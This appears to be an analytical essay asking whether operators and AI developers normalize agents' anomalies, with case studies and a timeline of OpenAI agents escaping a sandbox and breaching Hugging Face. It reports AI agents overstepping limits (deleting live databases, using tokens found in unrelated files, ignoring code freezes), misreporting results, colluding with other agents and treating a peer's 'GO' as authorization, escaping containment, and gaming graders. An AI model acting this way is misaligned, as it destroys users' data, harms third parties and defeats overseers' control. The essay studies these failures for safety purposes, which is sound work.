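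Production pressure, such as a deadline, can also make operators check less, even without a record of good behavior that leads them to trust the agent more. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described testing whether the agent's code worked, then shipping it without reading any of it. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

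### Can oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that operators lose skill as well as attention, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

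To judge an agent's action, an operator has to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People who delegate their work get less practice at this, so their approvals become less informed just as agents take on more. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions, so approvals from tired people could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even shallower.

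There is good evidence that skill matters. Anthropic reports that when a Claude Code session ran into trouble, experts at the task still reached a verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. There is less evidence that working with agents destroys skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of chatbots and older kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts, and interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues. In one of those interviews, a developer described spending a long time on a change as small as adjusting a font size because the agent had written the code. That sounds like unfamiliarity with one program, which an afternoon of reading the code could fix, rather than a lasting loss of ability.

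Critics might also reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect slower adaptation, but they don't show that people won't adapt.

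If skills do decline, reminding reviewers of the rules won't help those who can no longer tell that an edit was unnecessary. It might help those who still recognize such edits but have stopped minding them.

### Accepting what nobody asked for

There is much less evidence about people who knowingly accept an unrequested action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action in response to a prompt that described it in plain language.

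This group approved 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a minor overstep. Excluding that call, they approved about a third, and 12 of the 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. So some people will approve an overstep they can see, but this group refused most of the time and did much better than the testers who let the dangerous command through. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the plain descriptions and the short list of actions probably helped.

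A second group of 35 participants set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When those rules required them to decide on unrequested actions, they approved 67 percent. Yan can't say why the rate was so high. Choosing "ask" leaves the decision open, so these participants had no fixed standard of their own for judging the action.

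Somebody who agrees to the airport call once has only extended the task, as a diner extends an order by accepting a waiter's suggestion. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes on average and had nothing real at stake, so the experiment couldn't have detected normalization.

Some survey results suggest the opposite of normalization, with developers wanting tighter limits after dealing with overreach. Wu and colleagues found that 51 percent of developers stepped in when an agent changed more than they had requested. Of those who stepped in, 59 percent wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34 percent of the other developers. But a developer who no longer minded extra edits wouldn't have reported stepping in, so the survey is more likely to identify developers who still object than those who have stopped.

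The practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues also described anomalies as unwelcome surprises. One asked an agent to change a single project and found that it had changed others in the same workspace. After another refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, which the practitioner found "pretty bizarre". The researchers drafted a survey question about unexpected behavior but removed it after a pretest because the answer options seemed too restrictive.

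No published study seems to have tracked how operators react to the same kind of harmless anomaly as it recurs. Wu and colleagues leave others to test whether people review requests less closely as the number of requests grows, and Yan leaves long-term use to future work. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in the automated mode by default. This will make usage figures harder to interpret, because a high rate of automatic approval no longer shows that users chose it.

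Researchers do have material for such a study. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes cases from 20,574 real sessions in which agents departed from what developers wanted, and classifies about 10 percent of these cases as "self-initiated overreach". *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects coding sessions from 707 software projects, records where users corrected an agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. With such data, researchers could compare a developer's response to the first unrequested edit with her response to the tenth, and see whether objections decline faster when the earlier edits did no harm. They would also have to ask the developer what she had noticed, because if she didn't comment on an edit, the transcript can't show whether she accepted it or never saw it.

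## Does the Challenger account fit everyday deletions and overreaching edits?

Without a study that follows operators through a series of harmless anomalies, the argument that operators come to treat such anomalies as normal relies on comparisons with older disasters and accounts of single incidents. Software engineers borrowed Vaughan's idea before AI agents existed. In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu (2015) drew on his own career to argue that software companies come to accept bad and even dangerous practices as normal.

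The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) endorses and quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies let the output of language models trigger consequential actions even though the models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page or email that the model reads (prompt injection). Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax human review or drop it, and they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a large and widely reported loss.

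Rehberger's argument is strongest where there is an attacker. The rule of three assumes that each case is a random draw with the same chance of failure, but an attacker searches for an input that works and may not have started yet. A company whose agent has read 10,000 harmless emails has learned very little about how it will handle one written to hijack it. Unrequested deletions are mostly accidents, so a clean record is stronger evidence of safety for them. Rehberger is also writing about trust in a model's output, and people can trust output too much without ever having seen an agent do anything odd. His essay helps explain why operators might stop reviewing, but it doesn't examine whether they come to tolerate overreach they can see.

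### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers with the organizations behind the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in these cases and argue that all four now operate at AI companies.

Production pressure comes from competition between a handful of developers and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Prior success gives false assurance when a developer treats good test results and an uneventful release as proof that the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model. Structural secrecy keeps safety researchers' concerns from reaching or influencing the people who decide on a release. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, as developers define,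 run and enforce their own safety evaluations. Barkett and colleagues liken this to the certification of the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the work under the FAA's nominal supervision.

They call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That is too strong, because by the rule of three, a run of trials without a disaster does limit how high the disaster rate is likely to be. But the mistake barely weakens their argument, because they apply it to a series of increasingly capable models rather than to one system under stable conditions.

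Three Mile Island is the closest of the three cases to the everyday use of agents. The plant's operators had dealt with years of minor anomalies through informal workarounds, without reporting or analyzing them, because they couldn't treat every oddity as a crisis. A programmer who restores a folder an agent deleted and goes back to work has the same reason, and it is usually a good one. When a relief valve stuck open in 1979, the operators faced contradictory readings and a combination of faults that their training hadn't covered. The 737 MAX fits the four conditions for normalization less well. Boeing gradually gave a flight control program more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. These were design decisions rather than anomalies that someone noticed and excused, so they look more like Dekker's drift.

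Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. They chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, which can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's behavior is an anomaly. AI developers also know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. And a developer that revises its safety policy may be learning rather than lowering its standards, so "consistency is not proof". They propose tracking many revisions over time to see whether they follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization.

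They write about the developer, and the agent incident they cite is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. They don't study people who use agents in their daily work, so the best available evidence about those users is what the users themselves published after something went wrong.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin posted about his experience as he tested the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. His posts are unusually useful because they record what he noticed before the serious incident. According to Tom's Hardware, he had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", but seemed positive at the end of the eighth day because he liked the agent's response to his ideas and its writing.

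He then found that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had reportedly faked data and test results, and had repeatedly been told not to make changes.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered databases. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company introduced fixes, including separating databases.

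In a post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin recalled that he had started the day "excited to get back @Replit despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". Of these accounts, his comes closest to normalization, because he had set a standard, repeatedly seen the agent break it, and carried on.

But the post doesn't show that he accepted the broken freezes because they had done no harm. He also wrote that he and the agent had rewritten core pages that day and made them much better, so he may have put up with a fault he disliked for the sake of the work. His standard doesn't seem to have changed either. He kept telling the agent not to make changes, and afterwards he asked how anyone could use such a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". He also wrote the post after the deletion, when the earlier breaches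 must have seemed more important than they had that morning. There is good evidence that he had a standard and saw departures from it, but only weak evidence that he accepted them because they were harmless, and the evidence counts against his having adopted a new standard.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented recent case is the deletion at PocketOS, which sells software for running car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to April 24, 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

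PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. The volume contained both the live data and its backups. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

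The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. He spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data a few days after the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

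There was a written standard, because the agent's reply to Crane after the deletion quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible git commands "unless the user explicitly requests them". Git manages versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose plainly did. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot's own account, so the agent's "confession" is better evidence of what the rules were than of why the agent broke them.

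Crane doesn't describe any earlier odd behavior at PocketOS, but he lists earlier failures of Cursor elsewhere. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that he knew about these failures before the deletion and found them tolerable. Afterward, he called for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, and backups stored apart from the data. The record clearly supports only one of the four conditions before the deletion, the existence of a standard.

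Railway had also received a warning. On April 13, a customer deleted the wrong volume, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, as the documentation stated. Yet when Crane contacted Railway's chief executive about his own loss, the chief executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". This looks like structural secrecy, with frontline staff treating as routine something that their boss thought impossible. The evidence is thin, because he was answering in a hurry on social media and may have meant only that an agent shouldn't be able to do it.

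Before the PocketOS incident, Railway had left a hazard in place, but it hadn't normalized an agent's anomaly, since a person had made the earlier mistake and the command had worked as documented. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the API the agent used did not. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to every deletion and began to reassess its token permissions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

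Other customers drew different lessons. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one user had added a second kind of backup after reading Crane's post. Another wrote that people "should be fine" if they didn't leave a production key in a random file "like this guy did". That is true, but it treats the incident as one man's carelessness, even though Crane hadn't known that the key could delete anything.

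### A professor's notes and a missing folder

Office workers now have the same trouble. On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. Cross (2026) writes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude came back from lunch to find his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes gone. He restored them from Dropbox's version history.

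This was a near miss, because the agent couldn't reach the safeguard that saved the files. Baude treated it as one, publishing the story as a public service announcement about the dangers of using AI for mundane tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. His request implied a standard, since renumbering old notes doesn't require deleting a syllabus. He saw the departure and objected to it, so the case supports the first two conditions and contradicts the other two. Cross reports no earlier anomalies and no response from Anthropic, and notes that neither the model nor the way it reached Baude's files is public.

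Vanlightly describes a case from July 2025 in which the agent tried to do only what it was asked. A man trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asked it to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and lost each file it tried to move. It then checked the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. The user noticed the problem at once and asked it to restore the files, but it couldn't. He too published what happened. His case supports the same two conditions as Baude's, but he was only experimenting and had no earlier anomalies to get used to. Vanlightly doesn't mention a response from Google.

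### What incident reports leave out

None of these cases meets all four conditions, but that is only weak evidence against normalization, because the cases most likely to show it rarely become public. People write posts like Crane's when a loss shocks them. A team that restores a folder and jokes about it has no reason to publish anything. Bigger collections don't solve this problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but it leaves out harmless anomalies by design. Cyera also sells security products, so it benefits from a long list.

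Overreaching edits are even harder to find in public accounts. People eventually notice a deletion when they need the file, whereas an unrequested edit that passes the tests becomes part of the project. Lemkin complained about overwritten code, but the headlines were about the deleted database.

In principle, such edits could shift a standard without anyone deciding to shift it. Suppose an agent that should fix one function also renames variables in three other files, and nobody reverses the change. The next agent reads the new names and carries them into five more files. A reviewer who compares the second edit with the current code will find it modest, just as NASA's reviewers compared each burned O-ring with the last one they had accepted. She would have to compare the code with the original task to see how far the edits have gone beyond it.

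### Where the comparison breaks

The Challenger O-rings had a design criterion, but many agents work from only a short request. People can't abandon a standard they never had, so normalization in the strict sense is less likely. Uncritical acceptance is more likely, because they have nothing to compare an agent's action with.

The difference matters less for serious deletions than for overreaching edits. Lemkin had declared a freeze and PocketOS had written rules. According to Cross, a developer told Claude Code in September 2026 to modify only a copy of his files, and the agent deleted about 48,000 of the originals in 103 seconds. Nobody has independently verified that account, but if it is accurate, the instruction was very clear. With edits, an instruction such as "Fix the memory leak" doesn't settle whether a programmer would welcome tidying in the next file, so her idea of what is normal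 can shift without contradicting anything she wrote.

NASA and its contractors also reviewed the shuttle through a single chain of meetings, in which one approval could serve as a precedent for the next. People who use agents work alone or in thousands of different companies. When one user tolerates an agent's odd behavior, that doesn't set a precedent for other users, so the process Vaughan described is less likely among users as a whole. A company whose teams share an agent and a review procedure is much closer to NASA's situation.

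Scattered users can't easily learn from each other's near misses, though, and responsibility is scattered too. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) uses the term "distributed causation" for failures in which no single actor controlled every link in the chain. At PocketOS, Crane had stored the token, Railway had given it unlimited powers, and Cursor and Anthropic had supplied the agent that used it. Each could point to somebody else's mistake, and whoever does that has less reason to change their own practice. A known weakness is therefore more likely to stay in place, even if no group has formally accepted it.

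On the other hand, a vendor can tighten a standard for all its customers at once, just as it can loosen one. Prisma makes software that developers use to manage databases. For years, when a database no longer matched its plan, the software offered to reset it, which would erase all the data. Prisma removed that offer, and a later version refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person explicitly consents. Replit and Railway also tightened their products. These changes are the opposite of normalization, though Replit and Railway made theirs only after a customer's database had been deleted.

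The shuttle's design changed slowly, whereas AI models change every few months. People can reset their expectations with each new model, so they are less likely to build up a tolerance for one fault over several years. But they can also easily dismiss the last anomaly, since the next model may have fixed it. NASA's engineers reasoned similarly when a flight without damage followed a repair.

Crane expected to be told that he should have used a better model, and answered that he had been using the best one on the market. Three months later, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. One incident can't show whether the newer model made such mistakes more or less often, but it does show that a new version was not a good enough reason to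 forget about the old problem. On balance, rapid change probably makes people more likely to dismiss each anomaly but less likely to settle on a stable new standard. An agent can also take more harmless actions in a few minutes than the shuttle had safe flights before *Challenger*'s last launch, so its operator can gain false confidence much faster.

Finally, people can undo much of the damage that agents do. Lemkin, Crane and Baude all got their data back, whereas the loss of *Challenger*'s crew was permanent. People are more likely to accept damage they can reverse, and accepting it is often sensible when a restore takes only a minute. After the recovery at PocketOS, The Verge remarked that "everyone is vibe coding once again", meaning that people had gone back to letting AI write their software. The remark was a joke, not a finding, but it describes what one would expect if the recovery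 had reassured people.

Recovery is less dependable than these three cases suggest. In Antipov's case, backups saved only part of the data. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,000 files also wiped the local version history that could have restored them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work. Vanlightly points out that once a recipient has read an email, nobody can undo that.

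Better recovery can also hide the agent behavior that made recovery necessary. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) argues that these incidents are failures of tools rather than agents. Madden is right that a tool shouldn't let an agent destroy a database by accident, but Railway's 48-hour window doesn't stop an agent from searching unrelated files for a token and using it. The next time an agent does this, the customer may restore the volume within minutes and lose nothing. Unless somebody then asks how the agent got the token, a serious breach of its limits will be recorded as another harmless deletion.

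## What did OpenAI do with the signals it saw before the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI staff saw agents getting around their limits about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The breach is a better test of normalization than the deletions at Replit or PocketOS because OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026, gives a dated record of what staff saw and did while the agents' behavior still seemed harmless. The report is the company's own account, and it covers the agents in far more detail than the staff.

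### What the agents did and how people responded

From May onward, agents in OpenAI's research environment misused an internal service that supplied software packages, using it to leave notes for each other and reach the internet. In many of these runs, OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between agents or internet access. The first cases happened during training, and later ones during ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran ExploitGym in sandboxes and turned some safeguards off to see the most its models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

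| Date in 2026 | Agents | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Leave the first note on the message board | No recorded response |
| Around May 26 | Reach the internet through the package service | An internal team sees message board activity and disallowed internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gain administrator rights over the service and scan the network | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
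| July 4–6 | Overload the service until it fails | Responders take it offline, fix the known flaws and rebuild it |
| July 7–8 | Get back onto the internet and start a new message board | OpenAI resumes the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Compromise Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| July 19–21 | Take control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Staff notice, stop the evaluation and disclose the breach |

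### The observation in late May

The first note came from an agent that couldn't get a file it needed for its task and asked other agents to upload the file if they found it. Two weeks later, around the time agents first reached the internet through the service, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw "instances of disallowed internet access".

The first two conditions for normalization seem to hold here, since there was a rule and the team saw agents break it. But the rule was perhaps less clear in May than the word "disallowed" suggests. Some research runs had permission to use the internet through a controlled channel, and OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. Someone who saw agents swapping notes could have mistaken it for permitted activity.

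Outsiders can't judge the third condition, because OpenAI doesn't say what the team concluded or whom it told. It does say that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. This fits structural secrecy, but the evidence is weaker than at NASA, where investigators could compare what each level of review had received. The OpenAI team may have kept its observation to itself, or it may have told a manager who dismissed it. The July leaders would have been uninformed either way, but only in the second case would somebody have decided that the behavior was acceptable.

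The team may also have seen only a small part of the activity. On May 26, other agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, and doesn't say whether the team knew about it. But if someone had investigated where the agents were going, they might have discovered the activity on Hugging Face in May.

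### The advice of June 27

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were also using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

This decision comes closest to normalization of any on record. The responders understood that the agents were not working in isolation as intended, and the evaluation went on. No one is known to have noticed any damage by then. But the third condition requires that people accepted the departure because it had done no harm, and OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.

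Staff might have tolerated the scanning for a fairly innocent reason. ExploitGym tests whether models can hack, so an alert about hacking that leads back to ExploitGym may look like a false alarm, much as one more booster anomaly seemed routine at NASA. This is a weaker explanation for the message board, which wasn't part of the exercise. Staff may also have trusted the sandbox to contain whatever the agents did, but that would be harder to defend, because the responders had just found that the agents had a way into the surrounding network.

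The agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before, but OpenAI describes its responders finding evidence of this only on July 5. If the on-call staff didn't know, the problem they were accepting was more serious than they realized, and the run seemed harmless partly because nobody had looked further.

The fourth condition requires the June 27 advice to have become the new standard, as NASA's decision on shuttle flight 41-C did. There is no record of anyone at OpenAI citing the June advice to justify a later decision. On July 19, another alert led responders back to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, before anyone had connected it to Hugging Face. They were less tolerant of the agents' behavior than the on-call staff had been in June, which is the opposite of what normalization predicts.

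One could object that the July alert was more serious, and that the agents carried on for a week after June 27, until the service failed. That week is the best evidence that the advice worked as a standing permission, but the agents could also have carried on if the staff had closed the alert and nobody had checked the run again.

Stopping the run might not have prevented the breach, since the agents got out in July through a different, previously unknown flaw. But it would probably have given somebody a reason to examine the package service eight days earlier, while the message board was still visible.

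### The outage and the restart

The agents' heavy use brought the package service down late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and other changes that showed the agents had taken over the service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points it had identified, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the software. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

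This response doesn't fit normalization, because nobody accepted what the agents had done. The responders treated it as a security incident and made real repairs to the service, but then they ran agents in it again. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the "broader containment and alignment implications" were "not yet understood". Patching a program's flaws is a weak defense against agents that go looking for more. An agent reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on July 8, and another message board was running by that afternoon.

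Rebuilding the service had wiped the old message board, although the leaders in charge didn't know the board existed. But the research model had trained while the board was open and had been rewarded for some out-of-bounds behavior. Deleting the board's notes didn't remove whatever the model had learned.

Structural secrecy partly explains this failure to understand. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, eight days before the July incident began. If the leaders in July had had the responders' findings, they would have recognized this as the second incident in two weeks involving the same evaluation and the same service. But they already knew that agents had seized control of an internal system and kept it for days. Even without knowing about the message board, they could have asked why the agents had taken control and whether they would try again.

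### How the breach came to light

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed none of this. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and announced three days later that somebody had broken in.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Some people at OpenAI had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet against the rules, but those handling the inquiry apparently didn't suspect that the intruders might be the company's own agents. This is good evidence that knowledge of the earlier signals had spread little within the company.

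The alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn of its involvement.

### What the public record leaves out

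Outside investigators examined the incident, but not OpenAI's decisions about the signals it saw beforehand. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from July 7 or later.

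The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered June 26 to July 13, which included the advice of June 27, but the agreed questions were about the agents. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before publication. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The narrow scope was reasonable for six days' work, and METR was open about it, but it means the investigation can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of its staff.

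OpenAI hasn't said who received the on-call advice on June 27 or whether anybody more senior reviewed it. It also hasn't said whether the staff knew about the May observation, how often similar alerts had been false alarms, or what OpenAI would have lost by stopping the run. It says it is still reviewing these processes.

Another source gives some evidence of production pressure. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times story about two employees who had emailed executives months earlier. They were worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models properly during testing. According to the newspaper, which had seen messages, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

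If that is accurate, structural secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because top executives received this warning and chose speed. But the warning was about the monitoring of tests in general, and the on-call staff in June may never have heard of it. The research model behind most of the breach also had no release date to meet, although the same evaluation covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

### "Could have" or "should have"

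OpenAI published two versions of its main admission on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the milder wording, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the stronger wording and attributes it to the report.

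The difference may be an accident of editing, but it matters for the four conditions. "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" implies that the staff fell short of some standard for responding. It is hard to tell what that standard was, because OpenAI began writing specific rules on when to escalate misbehavior by agents only after the breach. The people deciding in June whether to stop the agents may not have had a standard to follow, although the agents did.

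Security practitioners interviewed by IANS, a cybersecurity advisory firm, have a simpler explanation: OpenAI neglected basic precautions. Jake Williams points out that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package service and still didn't add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His criticism fits the events of July well, when the agents were back on the internet for eleven days before an alert led anyone to stop them.

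OpenAI's own findings support him. The company was already using monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring for the kinds of behavior it found in this incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

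More monitoring would also have done little on June 27, when the alert came, the responders correctly worked out what was happening, and the evaluation continued anyway. Neglect and normalization can occur together, because people who have grown used to odd behavior have less reason to add another monitor.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between security practitioners and AI safety researchers. Many safety researchers treat the breach mainly as a crisis of alignment, meaning that the models pursued the wrong goals. Kapoor and Narayanan see it primarily as a failure of control, the security measures that limit what agents can do. They argue that known methods would have prevented the breach, but they don't think old security methods will be enough as agents improve. They also argue that companies haven't put enough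 emphasis on using known methods, and admit that they had been too confident companies would take basic precautions.

This reading better explains why the agents could get out than why staff let them continue. A control failure can begin with normalization, secrecy or a decision to save money, and the missing safeguard looks the same in each case. Kapoor and Narayanan do recommend organizational as well as technical changes, which suggests that they don't consider the problem purely technical.

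They also describe the public reaction as "fierce", even though the harm was relatively small. That counts against the idea that society at large has come to accept such behavior. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because the public reacted to a breach, while the staff in May and June saw agents that had apparently damaged nothing. Similarly, the public outcry after *Challenger* didn't mean that NASA's engineers had found burned O-rings alarming beforehand.

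### Agents that cited their peers

Something like a shift in standards also happened among the agents. METR found that over 90 percent joined the attack, out of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before it began. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

Some agents gave their peers as a reason. METR used AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Twenty-one wanted to help their peers or the group, and 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labor. But peers were rarely the main reason. Ninety-seven of the 100 hoped to learn about or reach the program that scored their tests so they could trick it. The labels overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

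One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the target in the exercise. According to OpenAI, another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead, writing that "GO authorization arrived!" No person had given that authorization. In a case that METR paraphrases, an agent found credentials for an outside service, noted that the message board didn't prohibit using them, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. In a third case, an agent wanted to replace a shared file that belonged to another agent. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar situation, called this a "precedent" and followed it.

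These agents had begun to judge their actions by the group's rules instead of the rules of the task, which resembles the shift at NASA. But they went ahead with the attack because they expected to gain something or because another agent had approved, not because they reasoned that earlier harmless steps made it acceptable, so the third condition isn't met. It is also unclear how much 533 agents running on two models resemble a group of people who influence each other, since similar models given similar tasks may reach the same conclusion with little persuasion.

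A few agents refused. One wrote that the others were "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part, and another objected that a plan to email a dataset's owner was manipulative. They had access to the same message board as the agents that joined, so peer pressure alone can't explain who took part.

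## Does the standard move from one model generation to the next?

After the July outage, OpenAI repaired its package service, but the repair didn't change what its research model had learned in training. A standard for agents can therefore loosen without anyone relaxing a rule. It might also loosen when a developer judges each new model against the last, or when operators respond to a better model by giving it more access.

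### What training rewarded

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A grader that checks only the result will also reward an agent that got the right result by going outside the task.

After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of past attempts for such cases. One task was to publish a post on a test social media site with an update time of noon on April 22, 2025, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser ran with root privileges (full control of the machine), and used them to change the time directly. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden original and copied it into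 its answer. Both agents received a positive reward.

Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs for the research model that carried out most of the breach. The frequency of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same over a training run, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

Broken training tasks probably contributed. If a task asks an agent to set the time on a site that has no control for it, every attempt that stays within bounds fails. If one attempt in a hundred goes out of bounds and succeeds, it gets all the reward, and the next hundred attempts may include two or three like it. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all. It also says that a capable agent should look for shortcuts in many tasks, so the boundary is hard to draw.

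When NASA's top-level review accepted some O-ring erosion in March 1984, the decision changed the people involved but not the likelihood that the next ring would burn. When a grader rewards an agent for breaking out of its task, the agent changes too, so the hazard can grow with each acceptance. Training can also reduce the hazard, because a developer can use it to penalize the behavior, whereas NASA would have had to redesign the joint.

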